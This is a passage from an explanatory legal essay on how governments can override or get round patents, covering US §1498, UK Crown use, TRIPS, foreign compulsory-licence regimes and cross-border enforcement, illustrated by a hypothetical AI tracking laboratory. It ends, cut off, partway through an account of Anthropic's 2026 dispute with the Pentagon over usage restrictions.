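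The licence protects the government's suppliers less than it protects the government. Northwestern University owns patents on lipid nanoparticles, which were also at issue in the Arbutus case, and sued Moderna over its vaccines in October 2024. Moderna argued that it was protected by a licence Northwestern had given the federal government, Moderna's customer. It lost that argument in autumn 2026, according to Law360's *Northwestern's IP License With Feds Doesn't Protect Moderna*.

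The ruling gives some help to a university that objects to a particular company, but probably not much against arms makers. Moderna's doses went mostly to the public. In a brief on Moderna's separate § 1498 defence, Northwestern University (2026) stressed that the contract called for vaccines for both the government and "the US population", and the university sought no damages for doses that went directly to government employees. A company that builds drones for the Army to keep and fly has a much better argument that it is using the invention on the government's behalf. The federal licence would not cover the same company's sales of drones to city police or private security firms.

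### Szilard and the Admiralty

Leo Szilard left Germany in 1933. In London that year, he realised that if an element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a chain reaction could release enormous energy. He applied for British patents in 1934 and wanted the idea kept secret. He first approached the War Office, which saw no reason for secrecy. The Admiralty accepted the chain-reaction patent in 1936, and the public could not read it until 1949.

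Szilard got the secrecy he asked for, but it covered only his patent, and other scientists did not need to read it to do their own research. He had not identified the reaction that would make a bomb possible. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found it in Berlin in December 1938, when their experiments split uranium, and physicists in several countries soon saw that a chain reaction might follow. Szilard urged his colleagues to hold back their results, but Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published anyway in April 1939, and Germany began a uranium programme the same year.

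Szilard had no control over the American bomb either. Fearing that Germany would build an atomic bomb, he pressed the United States to investigate building one, and during the war he assigned his nuclear inventions to the American government for about $15,000. His patents gave him no say in how the bomb was used, so in July 1945 he organised a petition asking President Truman not to use it on Japan before offering public terms of surrender.

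### Pollen and Isherwood

In the years before the First World War, the British inventors Arthur Pollen and Harold Isherwood built a system for aiming a battleship's guns at a distant moving ship. They wanted navies to buy it, as Katherine Epstein recounts in *Analog Superpowers* (2024). The system collected data about both ships, and a mechanical computer predicted where the target would be when the shells landed.

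Epstein argues that the Royal Navy copied the system and that the US Navy then did the same. When the inventors pursued their claims, both governments cited secrecy. A British royal commission on awards to inventors granted £30,000 in 1925, years after the Royal Navy had used its own version in the war. Another naval historian, John Brooks, gives more of the credit for that version to a Royal Navy officer, Frederic Dreyer.

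In the United States, their side sued the Ford Instrument Company, which made the US Navy's equipment. They needed the company's drawings to prove infringement, but in 1939 a federal judge in New York refused them access because the drawings contained military secrets. The Supreme Court cited his decision in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the leading case on the state secrets privilege. The Federal Circuit relied on *Reynolds* when it upheld the Navy's claim of secrecy against Crater.

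## Government use and compulsory licences outside the United States

When the Royal Navy built its own version of Pollen and Isherwood's gunnery system, British law already let government departments use patented inventions and settle the payment afterwards. Many other countries have similar rules. If the laboratory patented its tracking method in Britain, Germany, India and China, it would face much the same obstacle in each country as it would under § 1498, although the countries differ on who can order the use and what the owner receives.

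A state can override a patent in several ways, which people often confuse:

- **Government use.** The state or its contractor uses the invention and pays the owner, as under § 1498.
- **A compulsory licence.** The state gives someone permission to use the invention against the owner's wishes. The applicant is usually a private company that wants it for its own business. In 2017 Germany's highest civil court upheld a licence that let Merck keep selling an HIV drug after it failed to agree terms with Shionogi, the patent's owner.
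- **Wartime suspension.** The state takes or suspends patents because of their owners' nationality. During the First World War, the United States seized thousands of German-owned patents and passed many of them to American industry.

A company building drones for an army would rely on government use, but it would need a compulsory licence to sell the same drones to private security firms.

### What the treaty permits

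The World Trade Organization's TRIPS agreement covers government use and compulsory licences in Article 31, reprinted in the WTO's *Other Use Without Authorization of the Right Holder*. A state must consider each authorisation on its merits and limit it to a stated purpose. The owner can still license others and must receive "adequate remuneration". A court or another independent authority must be able to review the legality of the decision and the payment. The use must mainly supply the country's own market.

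The would-be user must normally first try for a reasonable time to get a licence on reasonable commercial terms. Refusing a licence on principle would not help the laboratory, because a failed negotiation satisfies this condition. States can also waive the condition in an emergency or for "public non-commercial use", which would normally include an army flying its own drones. A defence ministry therefore need not ask first, although it must promptly inform the owner if it knows that it is using a valid patent.

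Article 31 is stricter about semiconductor technology, which states may license only for public non-commercial use or to correct anti-competitive behaviour. If the tracking chip counted as semiconductor technology, this rule would hinder an arms maker with private customers but not an army.

Article 44.2 lets states limit the owner's remedy for government use to payment, as the United States does. A country could instead let patent owners obtain injunctions against its armed forces without breaching TRIPS, but few governments would want to. If a state broke these rules, the laboratory could not bring a WTO dispute itself, because only governments can.

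### The security exception

Even a state that ignored Article 31 might have a defence under Article 73(b), which allows a member to take action it "considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". The action must concern nuclear materials, or the arms trade and other supplies for a military establishment, or be taken during a war or "other emergency in international relations".

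In *Saudi Arabia* (2020), a WTO panel examined the emergency clause. Saudi Arabia had cut all diplomatic and economic ties with Qatar in June 2017, accusing it of supporting terrorism, which Qatar denied. A pirate service called beoutQ then began showing programmes belonging to the Qatari broadcaster beIN. Saudi measures prevented beIN from hiring local lawyers to sue, and Saudi Arabia failed to prosecute beoutQ.

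The USTR's *Third Party Submission of the United States of America* (2019) argued that the exception is self-judging, meaning that each state decides when it applies. The panel instead checked whether an emergency existed and whether each measure met a "minimum requirement of plausibility" as a way of protecting Saudi security. It found that obstructing beIN's lawyers met this requirement because Saudi Arabia was trying to end all contact with Qataris. The failure to prosecute did not, because prosecution required no such contact and the piracy also harmed rights owners from other countries.

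Qatar ended the dispute in April 2022 and did not ask WTO members to adopt the report, according to the WTO's *Annual Report 2023* (2023). The ruling therefore never became binding, though later panels may follow its reasoning.

A state that put the tracking method in its army's drones would easily pass the plausibility test. It could also rely on the clause about military supplies, which requires no emergency and which the panel did not have to interpret. It would struggle, however, to justify free use of the method in shopping centres on security grounds.

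### Crown use in the United Kingdom

Until 1883 the British Crown could use patented inventions without paying. In *Dixon v London Small Arms* (1876), the House of Lords held that private contractors had no such right. Parliament responded with a law that protected contractors but required payment, much as Congress later did for American shipyards.

The current law, the *Patents Act 1977*, lets a government department, or anyone it authorises in writing, use an invention "for the services of the Crown", even when there is no emergency. In 1961 the Minister of Health decided to use an earlier version of this power to buy a patented antibiotic more cheaply for hospitals, and the House of Lords upheld the purchases. According to the UK Intellectual Property Office's *Section 55*, the use need not benefit the Crown directly, and the power covers many uses by foreign forces visiting Britain. A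 police force is not a government department, but the Home Office could authorise it to use the tracking method.

The Act also covers equipment supplied to a foreign government for defence under an agreement with Britain. A British factory could therefore build drones with the laboratory's tracker for an allied army. A further power, which Parliament must activate, allows any use that a department considers necessary for "the efficient prosecution of any war".

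Field-of-use licences give the laboratory little protection against these powers. Suppose it licenses a British manufacturer to put the tracker only in farm drones, and the Ministry of Defence then authorises that manufacturer to build military ones. Section 57 makes the farm-only restriction ineffective for the military work. But it does not override a restriction that a department itself accepted in a contract with the owner, so a promise directly from the ministry would protect the laboratory better.

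The owner and the department can agree on payment or ask a court to set it. The owner can also claim the profits it lost by not winning the supply contract, but only if it had the capacity to fulfil that contract. A laboratory that makes no drones would therefore get no compensation for lost profits on a drone contract.

The Court of Appeal limited the contractor's defence in *IPCom v Vodafone* (2021). IPCom owned a patent on controlling access to a busy mobile network. Vodafone had tested equipment for a government scheme that gives emergency responders priority on the network, and the Cabinet Office had authorised Vodafone in writing to operate the scheme. The trial judge thought this authorisation was enough for a Crown use defence, even though Vodafone could have run the scheme without infringing.

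Lord Justice Arnold disagreed. He thought that authorisation to do a job does not cover a contractor who chooses to infringe when another method is available, and that the department must either expressly authorise the use of patented inventions or authorise an act that necessarily infringes. He reasoned that the supplier knows what technology it is using and can look for patents, while a broader rule could leave the government paying for inventions it had never heard of.

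Under the ruling, if the Ministry of Defence orders drones that can follow a lorry, and the contractor chooses the laboratory's method over others, the order alone would not protect the contractor. British government contracts often say that they give no authorisation under section 55, or require the supplier to cover the cost of any claim. If the contract gives no authorisation, the laboratory could sue the contractor and ask for an injunction.

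But a department can also authorise infringement after the fact. In *Dory v Sheffield Health Authority* (1991), a patent owner sued over machines for treating kidney stones, and the Ministry of Defence then authorised the supplier's past acts. The judge held that this removed the owner's claim. Arnold observed that, except in emergencies and for public non-commercial use, retrospective authorisation conflicts with Article 31's requirement to negotiate first. The power remains in the Act, so an injunction against a drone maker might last only until the ministry authorised the infringement in writing.

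The UK Ministry of Defence has rarely needed to authorise Crown use of a patent. In reply to a freedom of information request made in December 2017, it reported only one authorisation in the previous five years, which it gave in 2014 and never used. Most patent owners are willing to sell a licence, so these figures are weak evidence of what the ministry would do if an owner refused.

### Germany, India and China

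The table compares the main powers that each government could use to obtain the tracking method for its armed forces.

| Country | Who may order the use | For what purpose | What the owner receives | Can a court stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | A government department | Services of the Crown, including some foreign defence supply | A sum agreed or set by a court | Only if the use falls outside the department's powers or lacks authorisation |
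| Germany | The federal government or, for security, the responsible ministry | Public welfare or federal security | Reasonable remuneration | Yes, if the order is unlawful |
| India | The central government | Government purposes | Adequate remuneration, but possibly nothing for the government's own use | Only if the use falls outside the government's powers |
| China | The national patent office | An emergency or the public interest | A reasonable royalty | Yes, if the licence is unlawful |

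Under section 13 of Germany's Patent Act, only the federal government as a whole can order the use of a patented invention for public welfare, and it must tell the owner beforehand. For security, the defence ministry can give the order on its own or through a subordinate body, and it need not notify the owner in advance. The owner can challenge a ministry's order in the Federal Administrative Court and dispute the payment in the ordinary courts.

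India's Patents Act lets the central government, or anyone it authorises in writing, use an invention for government purposes. Separately, section 47 makes every patent subject to the condition that the government may use a patented process for the purpose "merely of its own use". The chapter of the Act that provides for payment does not apply to use under section 47, so the Indian army may owe the laboratory nothing for running the laboratory's tracking method. Section 157A also allows the government to revoke a patent in the interest of India's security. Revocation would also end the laboratory's rights against private surveillance firms in India.

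China's 2020 patent law, in force since June 2021, has no close equivalent to Crown use for foreign-owned patents. Article 49 lets the state spread the use of important inventions, but only those owned by state enterprises and institutions. For other patents, Article 54 allows the patent office to grant a compulsory licence in an emergency or when the public interest requires it. The office's rules let a central government department propose which company should receive the licence.

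A laboratory that wins an infringement case against a Chinese arms maker might still be unable to stop it from using the technique in drones without a licence. Under a 2016 interpretation by the Supreme People's Court, judges can decline to stop an infringer for reasons of national or public interest and order it to pay a reasonable fee instead.

### The European Union's crisis licence

Since 19 January 2026 the European Commission has been able to grant a compulsory licence covering the whole EU, according to Chambers and Partners' *New EU regulation on compulsory licenses in crisis or emergency situations*. *Regulation (EU) 2025/2645* (2025) allows this only as a last resort during a crisis, such as a public health emergency, declared under certain EU laws. The product must be indispensable for dealing with the crisis. The licence ends with the crisis, and nobody may export products made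 under it.

Article 2(4) excludes defence-related products, so the Commission could not use the regulation to license the tracker for a military drone. The laboratory is still subject to national governments' own powers, including Germany's section 13.

Surveillance is less clearly excluded. In a pandemic, the Commission might consider licensing a contact-tracing camera system if the declared emergency measures covered it. The Commission would have to show that the system was indispensable and that no voluntary agreement could provide it in time.

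### Russia's zero rate

Russian law distinguishes government use from compulsory licences. WIPO's *Articles 1360 and 1362 of the Patent Act (Chapter 72)* sets out both rules as they stood before 2021. Article 1360 lets the government permit use of an invention for national security, while Article 1362 provides for compulsory licences when an owner has not used an invention enough. The law firm Pepeliaev Group notes that a 2021 amendment limited Article 1360 to cases of extreme necessity but kept defence and security among its grounds.

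In October 2021 the Russian government set the payment for use under Article 1360 at 0.5% of the user's revenue from the invention. On 6 March 2022, less than two weeks after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Decree 299 reduced it to zero for owners linked to states that Russia considers unfriendly. Citizenship or a company's place of registration is enough to create the link, according to a translation in the National Law Review's *Russia Suspends Compulsory License Payments for Some Non-Russians* (2022). If a Russian arms maker earned 2 billion roubles from drones using the tracking method, it would owe 10 million roubles to a laboratory from a friendly country but nothing to an American one, regardless of the laboratory's views on the war.

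The decree did not cancel foreign patents. FIPS's *Background Paper on the Zero Remuneration Rate* (2022), from an institute of the Russian patent office, stresses that the government must still decide to permit each use. Morgan Lewis' *Russian Decree Undermines Value of Certain Patents* (2022) says the government had reportedly done so only twice by then, both times for medicines during the COVID-19 pandemic.

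Russia has since tried to make such permissions easier to obtain. www1.ru's *Russia to Use Foreign Inventions Without Owners' Consent* (2024) describes a government commission that can license foreign inventions to companies at least 75% owned by Russian citizens or state bodies. The commission can do this only after the patent owner has refused permission or failed to answer within a month. A bill submitted in January 2025 would give federal agencies wider powers under Article 1360, according to B1's *New draft law on compulsory patent licenses* (2025).

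A more ambitious plan would place the intellectual property of companies that left Russia under a state-appointed manager, who could license it without their consent. *Moscow legalizing theft of brands*, from the Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine, attributes the plan to Russia's deputy prime minister, Alexander Novak. The service has an interest in publicising such plans because Ukraine is at war with Russia. In March 2026, *Foreign companies left Russia after 2022*, from Euromaidan Press, reported that Russia was still preparing the legal framework. The plan covers software as well as patents, so it could extend to the laboratory's program.

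A zero rate based on nationality is hard to reconcile with Article 31's requirement of adequate remuneration. Russia would probably invoke the security exception. Under the panel's reasoning in the Saudi case, that defence would be stronger for drones sent to the front than for consumer goods.

### Objections of conscience

No country discussed here lets a patent owner block authorised military use on grounds of conscience. In the United Kingdom, an objection could reduce the owner's payment, because a court setting the terms of Crown use must consider whether the owner refused a reasonable request "without reasonable cause". The laboratory could argue that a sincere objection to weapons is a reasonable cause, but winning that argument would protect only its payment and would not stop the use.

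In Germany, the laboratory could ask the Federal Administrative Court to cancel an order that had no genuine security purpose. An inventor might also invoke the constitutional right to freedom of conscience, but that argument would be difficult because section 13 does not require the inventor to do anything. It only lets the government take away the inventor's power to forbid a use.

In India, too, the government can use a patented invention whatever the owner's reasons for refusing, and it can revoke the patent if security requires it. In China, the owner can challenge a compulsory licence in court, but the law does not list moral objections as a ground for doing so. Russia's Article 1360 makes no exception for conscience. Under the EU regulation, owners can comment before the Commission grants a licence but cannot veto it. The regulation leaves military use to national law.

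A patent owner can still decline to help a government use the invention. The British Act does not authorise anyone to disclose documents about an invention in breach of a licence, and the EU regulation imposes no duty to reveal trade secrets. A ministry that overrode the tracking patent would get the right to use the published method. If the laboratory had kept its code, training data and weights secret, the ministry's engineers would have to build a working tracker from the patent's description.

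## Enforcing a patent across borders

A government can only override a patent that exists in its country, and in most countries the laboratory would have none. A patent has effect only in the country that granted it, a rule called territoriality. Suppose the laboratory patents its tracking method only in the United States. A company in Turkey or South Korea can read the published patent, build the tracker, fit it to armed drones and sell them to any army outside the United States, without asking the laboratory's permission or paying it anything.

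The laboratory could apply in more countries, but it would have to choose them early. It generally has 12 months from its first application to file abroad, or about 30 months if it files an international application within those 12. Filing in ten countries costs very roughly $40,000 to $100,000 in official fees, translations and local lawyers. Getting ten patents granted and renewing them for 20 years could bring the total to several hundred thousand dollars. A large AI company could easily afford that, but an arms maker could still build its drones in a country where the laboratory has no patent.

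### Software copied abroad

American patent law applies to some conduct that crosses the border, and how much depends partly on the type of claim. The laboratory's sample claim covers a method, so suppose the laboratory also has a device claim, on a camera programmed to carry out the method.

In 1972 the Supreme Court allowed Deepsouth to make the parts of a patented shrimp-cleaning machine in the United States and export them unassembled to foreign buyers, who could put the machine together in under an hour. Congress responded in 1984 with section 271(f) of the patent statute, which in certain circumstances makes it infringement to supply the components of a patented invention from the United States for assembly abroad.

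The Supreme Court applied this rule to software in *Microsoft Corp. v. AT&T Corp.* (2007). AT&T had a patent on a computer that compresses recorded speech, and a computer with Windows installed infringed it. Microsoft sent master copies of Windows to foreign manufacturers, which made their own copies and installed those on computers they sold abroad. Justice Ginsburg's opinion held that Microsoft was not liable for the foreign computers. She reasoned that software in the abstract is like a blueprint, and that only a physical copy can be a component. The copies on the foreign computers were made abroad, so Microsoft had not supplied them from the United States.

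AT&T complained that this left a loophole, because a software company could avoid liability by making its copies overseas. Ginsburg replied that Congress could close the loophole if it wished, and that AT&T could obtain and enforce foreign patents. Justice Stevens, the only dissenter, thought a master disk was in effect a warehouse of components. He compared software to the roller that makes a player piano produce sound.

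Courts would probably treat a model's weights like Windows. An American company could send one file containing the tracker to a factory in a country where the laboratory has no patent, and the factory could copy it onto 10,000 drones. The company would infringe by testing the tracker at home, but not by sending the file. The result is less certain if the company installs the tracker on each foreign drone directly from an American server. The Court left a similar question open, although three justices would have found no liability because no physical part of the original disk ends up in the computer. The laboratory couldn't rely on its method claim either, because the Federal Circuit has held that section 271(f) does not cover methods.

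A recent case suggests that courts still apply *Microsoft* strictly. Columbia University won a $185 million verdict over Norton antivirus software, partly for sales to customers outside the United States. In March 2026, the Federal Circuit vacated the judgment in *Trustees of Columbia University v. Gen Digital Inc.* (2026). The court sent the case back to re-examine whether the patents covered only an abstract idea, and it rejected the foreign damages because the copies had been made and installed abroad, according to IP Update's *Code, copies, and consequences* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Preserve It or Lose It* (2026) advises that foreign sales of downloadable software generally escape American damages even if the master copy came from an American server. Columbia has asked the court to reconsider part of the ruling, arguing that it did request the jury instruction the judges said was missing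 (Davis, 2026, *Columbia Seeks Fed. Circ. Redo Of Axed Norton Patent Ruling*).

Section 271(g) covers products that are made abroad by a process patented in the United States and then imported into, sold or used in the United States. The section would help the owner of a method for making camera lenses, but probably not the owner of a method for training AI models, because *Bayer v. Housey* limits the rule to physical goods. Even if a court treated model weights stored on a chip as a physical product, the importer could argue that they were a trivial part of an imported drone, which the statute exempts.

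### Systems split between countries

An AI system can operate in two countries at once, with cameras in one and servers in the other. The leading case on such split systems is *NTP v. Research in Motion* (2005). NTP owned patents on sending email to wireless devices. Research in Motion, which made the BlackBerry, an early smartphone, argued that it could not infringe them in the United States because every message passed through a relay in Canada.

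The Federal Circuit ruled differently on system and method claims. It held that people use a system where they control it and benefit from it, so BlackBerry customers in the United States used the whole system there, including the Canadian relay. But using a method means performing its steps, and a method is used in the United States only if every step takes place there. Because the relay carried out one step in Canada, nobody had infringed the method claims.

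A surveillance firm could use this distinction against the laboratory. If its cameras in Chicago sent video to a server in Toronto that compared each frame with the stored images, the firm would not infringe the method claim. The firm's American customers would still infringe a claim on the system of cameras and servers, so the laboratory should include both kinds of claim in its patent application.

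*NTP* relied on an earlier case about a navigation system that the US government controlled from inside the United States, although one of its transmitters was in Norway. By the same reasoning, an operator in Nevada who steers a drone over another continent might be using a patented system in the United States. But if the operator works for the Air Force, the laboratory can claim only compensation.

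Research in Motion paid $612.5 million to settle in March 2006, while facing a possible injunction. The Justice Department had already told the trial judge that any shutdown must not cut off federal employees' BlackBerrys.

### Losses outside the country

A patent owner that proves infringement in the United States can sometimes recover money for losses abroad. WesternGeco had patents on a system for surveying the ocean floor. Its competitor ION made components in the United States and shipped them abroad, where they were assembled into a system indistinguishable from WesternGeco's (Chan Robles' *WesternGeco LLC v. ION Geophysical Corp.*, 2018). A jury awarded WesternGeco $93.4 million for profits lost on ten survey contracts (Leydig's *Supreme Court holds that foreign lost profits are recoverable*, 2018). The Supreme Court held, by seven votes to two, that patent law allowed such an award,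 because the infringement was ION's act of supplying the components from the United States.

In *Brumfield v. IBG* (2024), the Federal Circuit extended this reasoning to reasonable royalties, as Fish & Richardson's *Brumfield and Its Wake* explains. That matters to the laboratory because it has no sales to arms makers and so could not claim lost profits on them. But the patent owner in *Brumfield* still did not win royalties on foreign activity, because it had not shown that infringement in the United States caused that activity.

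Suppose an American company builds cameras covered by the device claim and exports them to a foreign army. The laboratory could seek royalties that reflect the army's use of the cameras. An injunction against building them in the United States would matter more to the laboratory, because it could cut off the army's supply. The company might respond by moving production abroad, which the laboratory's American patent could not stop.

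### Visiting craft and import bans

A foreign ship or aircraft can carry a patented invention into the United States without infringing. The rule goes back to *Brown v. Duchesne* (1857), in which the Supreme Court held that an American patent on ship's rigging did not apply to a French schooner visiting Boston. Section 272 of the patent statute now protects vessels, aircraft and vehicles that enter temporarily or accidentally, if their home country gives American craft the same privilege. The invention must serve only the needs of the craft and must not be sold in the United States. A foreign cargo ship could therefore use the tracking method to avoid small boats in New York harbour. A foreign aircraft that used it to follow people on the ground would have a weaker defence, because that does not serve the aircraft's needs.

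For goods that stay in the country, the laboratory could ask the US International Trade Commission (ITC) to ban imports under section 1337 of title 19. This may be its most useful remedy against foreign surveillance equipment, because the ITC does not apply the *eBay* test. The laboratory would instead have to show that a US industry exists around its patent, which it might do through substantial investment in licensing. The ITC must also consider the public interest, and the president can veto a ban on policy grounds within 60 days.

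An import ban from the US International Trade Commission (ITC) could keep infringing cameras from reaching shopping centres and city police, unless the laboratory's licensee had sold them abroad and so exhausted the patent. The ban could not cover an AI model sent over the internet, because the Federal Circuit held in *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015), a case about digital models of teeth sent from Pakistan to Texas, that the ITC can exclude only physical articles.

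An import ban also could not keep the cameras from the FBI or the Army, because Section 1337(l) exempts goods imported for the use of the United States with its authorization or consent. The patent owner gets a claim for compensation instead.

### Zoltek and the F-22

The law on foreign work for the American military comes largely from Zoltek's suit over carbon-fibre sheets. The state secrets privilege later kept Zoltek from obtaining evidence about the F-22 stealth fighter, but the first dispute was over where the work was done. The two main steps of Zoltek's patented method were heating fibres to turn them partly into carbon and processing them into sheets with a chosen electrical resistance. Lockheed Martin built the F-22 for the government using two fibre products. Suppliers made one entirely in Japan, and made the other by producing fibres in Japan and turning them into mats in the United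 States.

When Zoltek claimed compensation under § 1498, the government replied that subsection (c) excludes "any claim arising in a foreign country". Congress added those words in 1960, after the State Department pointed out that courts might read § 1498 to cover the use of inventions abroad. At least one person had already sued over such use, according to Knowledge Ecology International's *History of 28 USC 1498, as reported in Zoltek Corp v US*.

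The Court of Federal Claims agreed that § 1498 did not cover Zoltek's claim, but it allowed Zoltek to argue that the government had taken its property without the compensation the Constitution requires. A Federal Circuit panel ruled against Zoltek on both issues in *Zoltek Corp. v. United States* (2006). Relying on *NTP*, it held that the government was liable for using a patented method only if every step took place in the United States. It also held that an 1894 Supreme Court decision prevented Zoltek from treating infringement as a taking of property.

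Judge Plager dissented. He thought fairness required the government to pay when it benefited from a contractor's infringement, even if one step had happened abroad. Zoltek asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. The Department of Justice opposed the request, arguing that Congress had deliberately given patent owners narrower rights against the government than against private companies. The Court declined in June 2007 (Fortune's *Supremes dodge big patent case*, 2007).

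Zoltek then tried to sue Lockheed, the builder of a stealth fighter. The Court of Federal Claims reasoned that § 1498 protects a contractor only when the government can be liable in its place. Because of the foreign work, the government was not liable, so Lockheed had no immunity. The court allowed Zoltek to pursue an ordinary patent suit against Lockheed in Georgia under § 271(g) for importing or using the fibre products.

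The Federal Circuit ended that possibility in *Zoltek Corp. v. United States* (2012). Judge Gajarsa, who had sat on the 2006 panel, wrote that its ruling risked letting infringement suits interrupt purchases of important military equipment, "the exact result § 1498 was meant to avoid". The full court withdrew the 2006 decision, with only Judge Dyk dissenting. It held that importing or using the product of a patented process counts as using the invention under § 1498. Because the importing and use took place in the United States, the claim had not arisen in a foreign country and subsection (c) did not apply. Zoltek could again seek money from the government, and Lockheed was immune.

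The 2012 ruling does not help a patent holder when all the relevant conduct happens abroad. Gajarsa gave the example of Lockheed carrying out the whole process overseas and never bringing the products back. Zoltek would then have no claim against Lockheed or the government. Attraverso (2013) wrote that the decision left a "rather worrisome" gap in process patent protection.

The laboratory's method claim could easily fall outside § 1498 for this reason. Zoltek's process produced physical sheets that crossed the border, but tracking a lorry produces only information. If an American drone follows a lorry in another country and does all its processing on board, every step happens abroad, and the laboratory may be owed nothing. It could claim compensation for test flights in the United States. To be paid for the whole fleet, it would need a device claim, which would require the government to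 compensate it for each drone built there.

### One lawsuit over several countries' patents

A patent owner normally has to sue in each country where it has a patent. In *BSH v. Electrolux*, decided on 25 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union made it easier to combine those lawsuits. BSH, a German appliance maker, had a European patent on a vacuum cleaner that applied in ten countries. It sued Electrolux in Sweden, where Electrolux is based, for infringement in all of them. Electrolux disputed the validity of the foreign patents and argued that the Swedish court therefore could not hear the foreign claims.

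The Court of Justice held that a court in a defendant's home country can decide whether the defendant infringed patents from other EU countries, even if the defendant says they are invalid. Only the courts of the country that granted a patent can cancel it, so the home court may pause the case if there is a reasonable chance that those courts will do so. For a patent from outside the EU, such as BSH's Turkish one, the home court can generally decide validity as well as infringement, but its decision on validity binds only the two parties and doesn't remove the patent from the foreign register.

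Courts have since used the ruling widely. In July 2025 the Mannheim division of the Unified Patent Court, which 18 EU countries share, ordered Kodak companies in Germany to stop infringing a British patent owned by Fujifilm. The court's division in The Hague also refused to dismiss claims against Moderna over patents in several countries. ip fray's *Moderna, Genevant, Arbutus settle global mRNA patent infringement dispute* (2026) describes that decision as extending the ruling further. A worldwide settlement ended the Moderna case in March 2026.

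American judges may resist when European courts consider U.S. patents. In late 2025 the patent owner Onesta asked a Munich court to find that BMW had infringed U.S. patents. BMW went to a federal judge in Texas, who temporarily ordered Onesta not to pursue those claims, and Onesta dropped them. American courts are also reluctant to hear cases about foreign patents. In *Voda v. Cordis* (2007), the Federal Circuit held that a trial court should not have taken on claims under British, Canadian, French and German patents.

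Under *BSH*, the laboratory could sue a German drone maker with factories in Britain and Turkey over all three countries' patents in a single German court. But the laboratory would still need a patent in each country. The company could rely on each country's defences, so if the British Ministry of Defence had authorised the British work, the German court would have to take that into account.

### Why a foreign army is out of reach

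Even with the right patents, the laboratory generally can't sue a foreign army outside its own country. Under international law, a state is immune from other countries' courts for acts that only a state can perform, and military operations are the standard example. The EU rules that the Court of Justice applied in *BSH* also don't cover a state's liability for acts of state authority. If the French army used the tracking method in France, the laboratory would have to go to the French courts, under French rules on government use.

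States have less protection from lawsuits when they act like businesses. The American Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act allows some lawsuits over a foreign state's commercial activity. In *Republic of Argentina v. Weltover* (1992), the Supreme Court explained that whether an act is commercial depends on its type, not its purpose, so even a contract to buy bullets counts. The laboratory might therefore sue a state-owned arms company that sold infringing drones to American security firms. Following a lorry in a war zone is not commercial activity, and the American patent wouldn't apply there anyway. If the laboratory won a judgment against a foreign state, the Act would still prevent it from seizing the state's military property to collect the money.

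A private supplier normally has no such immunity. NSO Group, for example, was denied it when WhatsApp sued. The laboratory would do best to sue the drone manufacturer in a country where the laboratory holds a patent and the manufacturer has a factory or sales office.

### Export controls

Export controls can forbid transfers that a patent can't, because they apply to what leaves a country, regardless of who owns it or whether it is patented at its destination. Governments decide what needs a licence. In the United States, the Commerce Department handles most technology with both civilian and military uses, and the State Department handles arms. The controls can cover software and technical information as well as goods, and an exporter who ignores them can go to prison. In Britain, they can apply to a model's weights, although most AI models don't currently need a licence, as Azman (2025)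 explains in *Owning the Code, Losing Control*. He also describes how the British government used a separate investment law in 2022 to stop the University of Manchester from licensing imaging technology to a Chinese company. But SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reported in November 2025 that states are often unwilling to restrict technology in wide commercial use, such as facial recognition, and that controls on software are hard to enforce because people can send it electronically. Published information is generally exempt, so controls would not have kept Llama's openly released weights from Chinese military researchers, and they would not cover what the laboratory disclosed in its patent. The laboratory also has no say in who gets a licence, so a government could forbid it to send the tracker's code to a university in a rival country and still allow an arms maker to sell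 the same tracker to an allied army.

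## Refusing to supply: the Anthropic dispute with the Pentagon

A company that keeps its model on its own servers can turn a customer away without a patent or a court order, because nobody can use the model without the company's computers. A patent owner, by contrast, has to stop people who can already practise the technique. In February 2026 the American AI company Anthropic refused to agree that the Pentagon could use its model Claude for any lawful purpose, and the Pentagon responded by excluding the company as a security risk.

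### Control over access

If the laboratory offers its tracker only through hosted access, customers send in video and get back the positions of whatever they asked to follow. The laboratory can then check who its customers are, watch for suspicious requests and close an arms maker's account. It can also train the model to follow geese but not people.

This control doesn't extend to a rival's tracker, and it weakens once a customer has a copy. An army will rarely send classified video to a supplier's servers, so it will ask for a copy on its own network. The laboratory then can't see what the army does with the tracker or switch it off. It still has its contract, any restrictions it trained into the tracker before delivery, and the power to withhold the next version. Anthropic was in roughly this position with the Pentagon.

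### From a usage policy to an ultimatum

The fullest account of the dispute is in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Anthropic's usage policy for the department allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

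The policy was purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce it and could not directly see how the department used the model. The department had nonetheless given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on a new department platform, and the department asked Anthropic to allow it "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

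On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every department contract for AI services. A supplier that accepts this term can't set limits on use beyond those in law. In February a Pentagon spokesman said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The two sides therefore disagreed less about the department's plans than about who should set the limits. The contract wording still mattered because Congress can change the law and government lawyers are the first to judge what it allows.

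Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. On 26 February Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Department of War. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. A day later his under secretary, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei about the contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

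### What the Defense Production Act could compel

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require a company to accept contracts needed for national defence and to perform them ahead of its other work. Wilfully disobeying such an order is a crime. Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic but never did, so no court has decided what it would have required of the company.

The government could have made three demands, each harder to justify than the one before:

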